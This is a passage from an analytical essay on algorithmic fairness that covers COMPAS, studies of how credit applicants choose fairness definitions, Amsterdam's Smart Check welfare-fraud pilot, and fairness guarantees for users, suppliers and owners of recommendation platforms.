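Narayanan's mapping mostly describes a disagreement about the target and leaves out views that arise from the other dimensions. Someone who counts victims among the subjects of fairness will look at false negative rates, and may ask why COMPAS labelled 48% of white reoffenders low-risk. A defendant who cares about the scope may reject every figure in ProPublica's results, including the false positive rate, because the figures all describe groups and don't show whether the court decided this particular case justly.

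The boundary may matter most in practice. ProPublica and Northpointe both concentrated on the scores, but the harm from a wrong score depends on what the court does with it. Suppose one court releases everyone with a low score and gives everyone else a proper hearing with a lawyer. A defendant wrongly labelled higher-risk then faces some delay and worry before a judge considers the case. If another court detains everyone with a high score without a hearing, the same mistake puts the defendant in jail. The two courts could have identical false positive rates. Mulligan and colleagues also point out that a wider boundary brings in other remedies. For example, text message reminders may help more defendants turn up for trial, which benefits both them and judges, without anyone having to agree on a fair score.

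Some people would object to the system whatever its error rates. Narayanan later argued that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed might still be unjust, because it fails to respect them as responsible agents. A party that holds this view favours none of the definitions, and asking it to choose one would misrepresent its position.

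The analytic locates disagreements well, but it offers no way to rank the answers. Mulligan and colleagues also inferred most of the parties' positions from the public debate. They say judges in general believe in formal equality, which means treating people with similar risks alike regardless of race, but this is hard to reconcile with the judge who ignored the numbers.

### What decision subjects choose

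Two studies from 2026 sought the views of decision subjects, using participants with no expertise in AI who took the part of people a credit model might assess. Overlapping teams from the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu ran the studies. Both used the same 1,000 old German credit records and a simple model that predicted good or bad credit with 76% accuracy.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people and analysed the choices of 26. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a program built for the study. Participants chose which of the model's 20 input features, such as age or savings, mattered for fairness, and ranked them. They then matched each feature to a fairness definition, stated how much unfairness they would tolerate, and could revise their ranking. The program explained eight definitions in plain language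 with charts and worked calculations, and participants could also invent their own.

As in hiring, the mistake that hurts an applicant is a false negative, which here means rating a creditworthy person as a bad risk. The argument from roles therefore implies fairly clearly that applicants should want equal false negative rates, a condition known as equal opportunity. They should care less about predictive value, which measures how far a lender can trust a good rating.

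The results only partly support this. Participants paired a feature with a definition 128 times. They chose equal opportunity 20 times and equalized odds, which includes equal opportunity, another 10 times. According to the published counts, they chose equal predictive value on its own at most three times. Nobody chose statistical parity, although experts use it often. So the participants avoided the definitions that Narayanan's mapping assigns to the decision maker and to society. But they chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. This definition requires the model to give a person the same result if one fact about them, such as their sex, were different and everything else stayed the same. They chose consistency, a form of individual fairness, another 18 times. Together these two definitions, which compare individuals, were chosen more often than all the measures based on error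 rates.

Most participants also used different definitions for different features. Only six of the 26 used one throughout, while eight used two, ten used three and two used four. One participant chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, a self-devised definition for the loan's purpose, and, for gender, equal rates of good ratings among people who were alike in some other relevant respect. Participants often chose counterfactual fairness for age and for whether the applicant had given a telephone number, because they thought these features were irrelevant to repaying a loan. For foreign workers they most often chose equalized odds, which they valued because it covers both kinds of mistake. For gender, however, they chose seven different definitions between them. An earlier study of child-maltreatment predictions, which Luo, Nakao and colleagues cite, found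 that people mostly kept the same definition across features, but it offered them fewer definitions and fewer features.

The participants set strict limits. For the most popular pairings, the average gap they would accept ranged from 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign workers and others to 6% for counterfactual fairness by age. Developers commonly allow a gap of 10%, and one American legal benchmark allows 20%. The participants' expectations were high, but I am wary of treating their limits as fixed demands, because the tasks didn't require them to give anything up for a stricter limit.

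 Ten of the 26 also changed their ranking of features before the session ended.

The researchers left out of their analysis four participants who thought a fair model was one that relied on the right evidence of a person's ability to repay. One of them remarked that a bank does not act on morality alone. This is close to a lender's view, although the participants were playing the part of borrowers. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of outcomes, but it makes the group's views look more uniform than they were.

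Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, gave 18 participants more freedom. They first said in their own words what fairness meant to them, and then turned their ideas into tests that a computer could run on the model. They produced 47 tests:

| Type of test | Number of tests | Participants who made one |
|---|---|---|
| An existing definition of fair outcomes | 15 | 8 |
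| A combination of existing definitions | 8 | 6 |
| A new definition of fair outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model reaches its decision | 18 | 12 |

The largest group of tests, 18 in all, concerned the decision process. Ten banned certain features from the model, usually ones participants considered irrelevant, such as gender or a telephone number. The other eight limited how much a feature could count. One participant would include an applicant's gender in the model but give it no weight, and wanted credit history to count less than savings. None of the 18 required reasons, a hearing or an appeal, perhaps because participants were asked to design something measurable.

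Rules against using a fact such as gender may not produce the equal outcomes that other parties want because, as Mulligan and colleagues note, other facts in the data can carry the same information. The participants may have accepted that. Such a rule can express a view about which reasons a lender is entitled to act on, regardless of the results.

Three participants independently came up with the overall false negative rate as a test. They wanted to protect creditworthy people in general from mistakes, and their tests did not compare groups. Equal error rates would not satisfy someone who thinks there are too many errors. Citron had made a similar complaint about COMPAS.

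The two studies show that people in the same role differ a great deal. They can't show how much roles differ, because neither included lenders or regulators, and their small samples were mostly young, well-educated people. Comparisons between roles must come from other sources, such as interviews with job seekers, recruiters and lenders, or research on welfare recipients. For now, knowing that someone is a decision subject seems to be a reasonable guide to which definitions they will ignore, but not to which one they will choose.

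### Which demands a party can defend to the others

A party's preferred definition of fairness can serve its interests and still be justified. Defendants want fewer mistakes against defendants, judges want a convenient tool, and Northpointe had a commercial reason to prefer a measure that its product passed. These interests give some reason to doubt that the parties are arguing about fairness at all. But whether a party could defend its demand to the people it would disadvantage is a better test of fairness than whether the party benefits.

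Some demands fail this test. A benefit applicant who has lied on the form would like the screen to miss more lies, but can't give the city or the honest applicants a reason to agree. The same applicant could defend the narrower demand that the screen not catch liars in one group more often than equally dishonest people in another.

A defendant who says "label me low-risk" is in a similar position. But a defendant who says that an innocent person's chance of a wrong label should not depend on race is stating a principle that white defendants could also accept, because it would protect them if the figures were reversed. Judges already accept a related principle, the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which Mulligan and colleagues cite. How the court equalises the rates also matters. Raising the white false positive rate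 in Broward County to the black rate would have wrongly labelled another 318 white defendants higher-risk and helped nobody. A black defendant could hardly defend that to them, but could defend lowering the black rate.

The stronger argument for the judges' demand is that a label that means the same for everyone protects defendants as well as judges. If a higher-risk label is wrong more often for one group, people in that group who receive it have a legitimate complaint. Northpointe's argument about practical use is much weaker. It explains why a judge can't use the false positive rate when deciding a case, but it gives the 805 black defendants who were wrongly labelled higher risk no reason to accept the system.

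The case for group balance depends more on the setting. Detaining an extra defendant simply to even out the numbers would be hard to justify. The case is stronger where uneven policing has inflated one group's recorded risk, because members of that group should not be penalised for how they were policed.

The studies offer some evidence that people can reason in this way. Luo, Nakao and colleagues did not tell participants whether the model would rate them as good or bad credit, so nobody could pick the definition that favoured their own result. In the study by Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 13 of the 18 participants deliberately considered biases that other people might face, while five drew on disadvantages of their own. One of those five had previously been turned down for being an immigrant and wanted protection against bias by nationality. Although this demand came from personal experience,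 it would protect every immigrant, and the participant could defend it to people born in the country. However, no one in either study had a real loan at stake, and people may be less impartial when they do.

This test rules out the crudest demands, but the main conflict over COMPAS remains. Judges can defend equal predictive value to defendants, and defendants can defend equal false positive rates to judges, but the impossibility theorems show that an imperfect score cannot provide both when base rates differ. The theorems do not rule out other defensible demands. Mulligan and colleagues find that most parties want assessments to rest on relevant and accurate information, and that individuals want to be able to see, challenge and correct mistakes in time. A court needs money and staff to meet those demands, but it does not first have to settle which error rate should be equal.

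## Protecting a system and protecting the people it judges

An official in the invented city might defend a stricter benefit screen by saying it protects the system. "The system" could mean three things, and a change that helps one can damage another.

| What "the system" means | Examples | What protecting it demands |
|---|---|---|
| The technical tool | The scoring software, or a spam filter | Reliable scores, current data, and resistance to people who try to manipulate the result |
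| The institution that the tool serves | The welfare office, or the company that runs a platform | Little fraud and spending within budget, or content clean enough that people keep using the platform |
| The community that depends on both | Taxpayers and residents who may need help one day, or readers and publishers | Money that reaches the people entitled to it, or a place where people can find and publish real posts |

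Decision subjects, by contrast, need wrongful flags to be rare and fairly distributed, and they need reasons for decisions and a way to correct mistakes. They belong to the community too, but they bear most of the harm from wrongful flags.

An institution can also harm the community while trying to protect its budget. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration ran a system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. *AI Debris* (2026) recounts that a parliamentary inquiry found the administration had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and had often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. The benefit exists to help families like these, so the administration failed the community as well as the claimants.

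### When the aims coincide and when they part

Better information often helps everyone. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of someone who once had too much money to qualify for benefits but no longer does. If the city hasn't updated its records, its algorithm will wrongly classify the person as ineligible. The claimant loses an income, and the city makes an unlawful decision.

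A missed error can hurt the applicant too, because a welfare office that later discovers an overpayment may demand the money back. Catching honest mistakes early therefore protects both the budget and the applicants who made them.

People who benefit from mistakes have different interests. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) shows that making an algorithm more accurate can leave a person better or worse off, depending on how its errors affect them. An applicant with hidden savings, for example, is better off with a screen that fails to detect them. The city can reasonably ignore that preference, but other conflicts involve people who have done nothing wrong.

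Applicants want to know why the screen flagged them, but fraudsters could use a full list of risk indicators to learn what to hide. According to a document sent to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, in its 2025–2026 session, public bodies may have to withhold indicators that people could manipulate, provided they can justify the exception. This conflict is often smaller than it seems. For example, telling an applicant that her bank statement doesn't match her declared savings lets her correct a mistake and reveals little about how the screen scores anyone else.

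Objections to a system can also concern privacy. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. Making the system more accurate would not necessarily have met that objection, since greater accuracy may require more personal data.

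Even when a scheme reduces the total number of checks, it can concentrate them on fewer people. An Australian survey, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, described a scenario in which a department checked groups at high risk of overpayment twice as often as before. This uncovered more debts, saved money and spared other people some checks, but innocent people in the high-risk groups were checked more often. Only 38.9% of respondents supported the scheme, although it was the most popular of the survey's social services scenarios.

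### Putting a price on each kind of error

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook made such trade-offs explicit. It starts with a doctor deciding whether to give chemotherapy to patients who may have cancer. A false positive means needless chemotherapy, and a false negative means untreated cancer. Suppose a false positive does 1 unit of harm, a false negative does *c* units, and *p* is the probability that a patient has cancer.

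1. If the doctor treats the patient, the treatment is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*.
2. If the doctor does not treat the patient, the cancer goes untreated with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *cp*.
3. Treatment is the cheaper choice when 1 − *p* is less than *cp*, which means when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*).

If an untreated cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, *c* is 4 and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If eight patients each have a 25% chance of cancer, treating them all produces six needless treatments, for a total harm of 6, while treating none leaves two cancers untreated, for a total harm of 8, so the doctor should treat them. If ten patients each have a 10% chance, treating them all produces a harm of 9 from nine needless treatments, while treating none produces a harm of 4 from one untreated cancer, so the doctor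 should not treat them.

A spam filter follows the same formula, but its mistakes harm different people. A false positive harms the publisher whose genuine post is removed, and a false negative harms the reader who sees spam. Bakalar and colleagues suppose that a platform treats a false positive as ten times as harmful as a false negative. That makes *c* 0.1 and the threshold 1/1.1, or about 91%. If 100 posts each have an 80% chance of being spam, removing them all would lose 20 genuine posts, for a total harm of 20, and leaving them up would show readers 80 spam posts, for a total harm of 8, so the platform leaves them up. At a 95% chance, the totals are 5 and 9.5, so it removes them.

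If only publishers' losses counted, *c* would be close to zero and the filter would remove almost nothing. But Bakalar and colleagues note that honest publishers want some filtering so that spam doesn't bury their posts. Readers would prefer a higher *c*. If the platform counted both errors equally, it would remove anything more likely than not to be spam.

In the cancer example, the patient bears both risks, so a doctor could in principle ask the patient how to weigh them. In the spam example, the risks are split between publishers and readers, so neither group can answer for both. Someone has to choose *c*, which sets how much one group's losses count against the other's. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge this and want the people responsible for the product and its policies to choose it openly. Their formula helps because it turns a vague promise to "balance" interests into a number that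 publishers and readers could dispute. But it has no separate term for the platform's own interests, even though the platform sets *c*.

The formula also implies that if each kind of error is as bad in group A as in group B, the threshold should be the same for both, whatever their base rates. Error rates can then differ widely. In the chemotherapy example, the same 20% threshold leaves 22% of women's cancers and 43% of men's untreated. Bakalar and colleagues argue that equalising those rates would make at least one group worse off without helping the other. Their argument is convincing when the same patient would bear the harm of either error, but less convincing for a benefit screen, where a wrongly flagged applicant gains nothing from the money the city saves on other people.

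The formula can also be used in reverse to find the value of *c* that an existing threshold implies. If a system acts on cases above a probability *t*, that value is (1 − *t*)/*t*. Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If a score of 0.56 had meant a 56% chance that an application deserved investigation, *c* would have been about 0.8, which treats a missed case as slightly less serious than a needless investigation. But the scores probably overstated the real chance. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. If the real chance at the threshold was 25%, *c* was 3, so the city was in effect treating a missed case as three times as serious as a needless investigation, perhaps without realising it.

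### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of Amsterdam's Smart Check project. The city began designing the system in 2019 to replace caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. Under the existing process, a caseworker read each new application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

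The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, also mentions keeping benefits affordable. The city was therefore promising to protect the institution, the community and the applicants at once. A flag would not automatically lead to a rejection. One investigator would check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third employee would make the decision.

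The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could still learn a bias against that group.

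#### Choosing a measure

In Lighthouse Reports' results for the original model, the group that fared worse depended on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants had a higher flag rate, false positive rate and false positive share, while Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate. The same figures imply that the model missed about 56% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation and 41% of the non-Dutch ones. These figures come from the city's test data, in which about half of the applications deserved investigation, so they don't predict how many ordinary applicants the model would have wrongly flagged.

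The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it was concerned about how needless investigations affect people. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. That criticism has some merit, since the false discovery rate shows how much of the investigators' work is wasted. But the rate also matters to applicants. Lighthouse Reports points out that if flags are wrong more often for one group, the model may violate equal treatment norms.

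The city's choice also disadvantaged honest non-Dutch applicants. Even if the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share from 17.68% to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant, because honest people made up a smaller part of the non-Dutch group.

#### Correcting the model

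To reduce the bias, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that did not deserve investigation, it did the opposite. This made the model less likely to associate facts common among non-Western applicants with errors. The original model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants at almost twice the rate of Western applicants, and reweighting nearly removed that gap. In internal tests, the new model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

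The original model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports concluded that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

That is too strong, because better prediction can narrow several gaps together, as it did for the invented benefit screen. Suppose better information had halved the original model's wrongful flags in both groups without losing any correct ones. All four gaps would have narrowed:

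| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Original model | Half as many wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |

Amsterdam ran into a trade-off because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch ones. Removing wrongful flags from the non-Dutch group alone makes that group's flags even more reliable, which widens the gap in false discovery rates. The reporters described a real result of one correction to one model, but the trade-off is not mathematically inevitable.

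#### The live pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. The city planned to start in March 2023. The Algorithm Register gives April to July, the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The most likely explanation is that the pilot started on a small scale in April and expanded in June. The Pulitzer Center says the pilot began with a limited set of applications that a human also reviewed, and Lighthouse Reports says the model checked every new application from June to August.

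The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could have real consequences. The original model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants, but the reweighted one was more likely to wrongly flag women, by 22%, and Dutch applicants. It also sent more people for investigation than before, and its flags were barely more likely to be right than those of caseworkers.

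Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversal is harder to explain. The city had tuned its correction to one set of past cases, and that correction may have been too strong for the people who applied. Chance may also have contributed, since only some of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged.

The city's account is more favorable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reporters' account is better supported because they published the counts behind it. But the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening by the summer, so neither the city nor the reporters could compare the model with the caseworkers on the same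 applications.

#### The objection to the whole project

The city's Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, had asked the city to stop long before the pilot. City staff presented the plan in late 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, recalled that people wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council gave its advice in March 2022, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It objected to using age as a sign of risk, and to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered processing everyone's personal data in this way disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

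The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application and that it was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud. This weakens the argument from the 3% figure, but it doesn't address the objection to profiling people. The city dropped age and some other variables and continued. Those changes dealt with the council's complaints about the tool, but the council objected to the city using such a tool at all, and no improvement in accuracy could resolve that objection. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the full council would ever have supported Smart Check and thought there was too much emotion in the group.

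Some people still reject such projects outright. Amnesty International wants a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them before a ban takes effect (Van Trigt, 2026). Hans de Zwart, the outside adviser who had called Smart Check's problems unfixable, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such a tool would serve claimants and the community but increase the institution's spending.

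#### The end of the project

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning and others had wanted perhaps another year of testing, but he admitted the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Council members agreed to end the project the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to the autumn of 2024, but the record of the alderman's announcement is more reliable. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

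Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about this. The city had replaced a tool it could not prove was fair with a process it had reason to think was unfair. It promised a report on bias among caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

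### What claimants and other people will accept

An institution might try to settle such trade-offs by asking the public. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested whether welfare recipients and non-recipients want the same thing. They ran three online studies with 3,249 participants in total. Some participants answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

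| Study | Participants | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| United States, representative sample | 987, of whom 20% were claimants | AI that decided 1 to 6 weeks faster than public servants, with 5% to 30% more false rejections |
| United Kingdom, balanced sample | 1,462, of whom 48% received Universal Credit | AI that decided 0 to 3 weeks faster, with 0% to 20% more false rejections |
| United States, balanced sample | 800, of whom 50% were claimants | Pairs of AI programs with different waiting times and false rejection rates |

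In the first two studies, participants rated each option from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for a decision one week sooner, and Britons would accept 5. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use AI, by 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in the United Kingdom. Because only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants, the overall average was about 1 point from the non-claimants' average and nearly 5 from the claimants'. An agency that relied on the overall average would mostly be following the views of people the system does not judge.

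Non-claimants also misjudged claimants, overestimating their willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the American study. The overestimate was 4.2 points in the British study, even though non-claimants there earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than a point on average, but American claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

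When participants in the third study chose between two AI programs, both groups gave similar weight to accuracy, but claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as the other group did. This result complicates the assumption that claimants dislike AI because they fear wrongful rejections. They may care about something that the studies didn't measure. It does not seem to be a right of appeal, since telling some British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. However, a sentence in a survey is a weak test of how a working appeals process would affect those preferences.

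The differences between the groups are modest, and the choices were hypothetical. The studies also concern false rejections, whereas Smart Check could only trigger an investigation. Even so, they are good evidence that officials should ask claimants directly instead of relying on general opinion or their own sympathy. They don't show how much authority the answers should have.

### Whether the operator can be trusted

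The city behind Smart Check tested its model, showed it to outsiders and stopped when the results were bad. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) argue in *POTs* that most fairness methods assume such an operator. The operator uses these methods to adjust its system, which helps only if it knows what people need, can afford to provide it, and wants to.

Kulynych and colleagues begin with an ideal operator that pursues both its own benefit and society's. Among the Pareto-optimal designs, where neither benefit can increase without reducing the other, it picks the one it believes is best for society. Even this operator does harm if its idea of social benefit leaves something out. For example, a police force might equalise wrongful patrol dispatches across districts while still sending too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods. For one class of benefit functions, Kulynych and colleagues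 show that the loss to society grows roughly with the square of a small error in judging people's needs, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Real operators may do worse, because some profit by letting harm fall on other people.

Evidence from other welfare agencies gives this criticism some support. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that an internal analysis at the UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, had found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had had the analysis since the previous December. Whether or not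 an algorithm was involved, the case shows that an institution can measure unfair treatment and leave journalists to disclose the results.

A system intended to help people can also put them at risk. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits office Dienst Toeslagen has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that colleagues who look for abuse of benefits could also read the advisers' notes. The national audit office raised this concern in May 2025, and the algorithm was still in use in December 2026, without an entry in the public register. An audit that compared error rates in selecting parents would have missed this risk, which came from what the office could do with the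 information afterwards.

One reply to Kulynych and colleagues is that outsiders can use fairness measures without the operator's goodwill. ProPublica tested COMPAS using public records it had requested. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an independent audit of a public employment agency's system, based on five years of real decisions. Courts can also force an operator to act, as in the SyRI case. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes another case, in Idaho, where the state used an algorithm to set care budgets for people with disabilities. A lawsuit made the algorithm public, and the court found it unconstitutional. In cases like these, critics can measure a system against a definition of fairness, and a judge can examine what they find.

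The reply works best where the law gives outsiders access. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material from other agencies. In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The reporters saw no sign of manipulation but acknowledged that the city could have supplied false numbers, so even this unusually open audit required some trust in the operator. Publishers who want to check a private platform's spam filter usually have less information, because public records laws generally do not cover private companies.

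## Fairness among the users, suppliers and owners of a platform

After filtering out spam, a platform still has to decide which of the remaining posts, jobs or homes to show each visitor. Visitors look at only a few results, so suppliers compete for places near the top of the list. A conflict can remain even if the platform predicts perfectly what every visitor wants, whereas perfect prediction would have ended the conflict over error rates in the benefit screen.

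The suppliers are the people or firms, such as sellers, musicians and landlords, whose items the platform recommends. The users receive the recommendations, and the owner runs the platform and usually earns money from it. Researchers call the attention that a supplier receives "exposure".

### Sharing out a ranking

Suppose a booking site lists three guest houses, A, B and C. Each visitor opens one listing, and 60% open the first on the page, 30% the second and 10% the third. Guest house A suits 50% of the visitors who open its listing, B suits 45% and C suits 20%. The site's operator knows all these figures.

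| Order of the listings | Openings per 100 visitors (A, B, C) | Visitors who find a suitable place |
|---|---|---|
| Most suitable first | 60, 30, 10 | 45.5 |
| A and B take turns in first place | 45, 45, 10 | 44.8 |
| All three take equal turns in every place | 33.3 each | 38.3 |

Putting the most suitable listing first gives A twice as much exposure as B, although A is barely better. The site can correct that and lose less than one satisfied visitor in 100. Giving C an equal share as well loses about seven. The conflict would disappear if a third of visitors preferred each guest house and the site could identify who preferred which, because it could then show everyone their favourite first and still give the guest houses equal exposure.

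The interests of the three parties can be written as formulas. Let *p*ⱼ be the share of visitors of type *j* (families, say), and let *x*ᵢⱼ be the chance that a visitor of that type sees item *i*.

- **User fairness** concerns the quality of service that each type of user receives, *Q*ⱼ = Σᵢ *u*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ, where *u*ᵢⱼ is the value of item *i* to a user of type *j*. A strict version requires the same quality for every type.
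- **Supplier fairness** concerns each supplier's exposure, *E*ᵢ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ. A strict version requires equal exposure for every supplier.
- **The owner's interest** is expected revenue, *R* = Σᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ*y*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢⱼ is the chance that a user who sees the item buys it and *r*ᵢ is what the owner earns from the sale.

Suppliers may care more about sales than exposure. If every visitor who finds a suitable place books it, the site would have to give A 22% of all openings, B 24%, and C, which suits the fewest people, 54% to equalize bookings. Each guest house would then get about 11 bookings per 100 visitors, but only 33 of those visitors would find a suitable place.

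Job matching is harder because both sides have limited attention. In *MODE*'s (2026) model, a candidate has to notice a job and apply, and then the employer has to read the application and want the candidate. If a candidate has a 40% chance of applying, the employer has a 30% chance of reading the application, and half of the applications it reads lead to a match, the candidate's chance of a match is 6%. Recommending the same job to more people can push the candidate's application down the pile, where the employer is less likely to read it. This reduces the candidate's chance of a match even though their own recommendations haven't changed.

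Better information can reduce how much of this attention is wasted. Kaazempur-Mofrad, Dai and He (2026), in *A Statistical Market-Design Framework for Academic Job Markets*, studied university departments that must choose whom to interview without knowing which candidates really want the job. They proposed a standard questionnaire about candidates' preferences to help departments estimate who would accept an offer. On data from American statistics departments, the method substantially raised the number of matches and reduced failed searches. The study measured the quality and number of matches, not their fairness, but fewer wasted interviews would leave more for other candidates.

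### Guaranteeing each side a share

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* that a plan designed for one side can be disastrous for the others. To put numbers on their example, suppose a shop sells 100 items and shows each visitor one of them. Every visitor shown item 1 would buy it, but only one in 100 would buy any other item they were shown. The owner earns $10,000 from a sale of item 2 and $1 from a sale of anything else.

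If the owner shows everyone item 2, it earns an average of $100 per visitor, but 99% of visitors see something they don't want. If it shows everyone item 1, every visitor is satisfied and the owner earns $1 from each. In both cases, the other 99 items get no exposure. Giving every item equal exposure earns the owner about $1.02 per visitor and satisfies only 2% of visitors. The example is deliberately extreme, so it shows only that plans that favor one side can fail badly, not that they usually do.

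Chen and colleagues' alternative, which they call Problem (FAIR), works in four steps:

1. The platform chooses an outcome that matters to suppliers, such as exposure or sales, and a rule for sharing it fairly. One such rule, maxmin fairness, makes the worst-off supplier as well off as possible. The platform then works out what each supplier would get under that rule.
2. It works out what each type of user would get if it always showed them the item they value most.
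3. It chooses two fractions between 0 and 1, δ<sub>I</sub> for items and δ<sub>U</sub> for users.
4. It looks for the plan with the highest revenue that gives every item at least δ<sub>I</sub> of its amount from step 1, and every type of user at least δ<sub>U</sub> of its amount from step 2.

Because the guarantee covers each type of user separately, the platform can't meet it by serving families very well and business travellers badly.

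Suppose the booking site now shows each visitor a single guest house and earns €10 from a booking at A or B and €40 from one at C. It would earn €500 per 100 visitors by always showing A, €450 with B and €800 with C, so the owner would prefer to show only C. Visitors would do best if the site showed only A, which would suit 50 of every 100. Under maxmin fairness for exposure, the site would show each guest house to a third of visitors.

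If the site sets δ<sub>I</sub> at 0.6 and δ<sub>U</sub> at 0.8, each guest house must appear to at least 20 of every 100 visitors, and at least 40 must see a place that suits them. The most profitable plan that meets both guarantees shows A to 50 visitors, B to 20 and C to 30, and earns €580.

The price of fairness is the share of its maximum revenue that the owner gives up:

price of fairness = (maximum revenue − revenue with the guarantees) / maximum revenue

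Here it is (800 − 580)/800, or 27.5%. The guarantee to suppliers alone would cause a loss of about 16%, and the guarantee to users accounts for the rest. The site could not combine full equality of exposure with the guarantee of 40, however much it gave up, because full equality would leave only 38 visitors with a suitable place.

A high price comes mainly from a gap between what earns the owner the most money and what the other parties want. If C paid the same €10 commission as the others, the owner would already prefer to show A, and the same guarantees would cost the owner 14%. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the price that grows with this gap. They find the guarantee that the most profitable plan misses by the most, then multiply that shortfall by a constant that depends on the structure of the problem. Stricter guarantees can raise the price but never lower it.

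They also tested their method in a simulated shop, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery to estimate what five types of customer would buy. They chose 30 products on which the types differed most. Two earlier methods, designed to be fair to users and suppliers without considering revenue, cut the shop's revenue by about 38%. With both fractions set at 0.2, Problem (FAIR) cut it by at most 10%.

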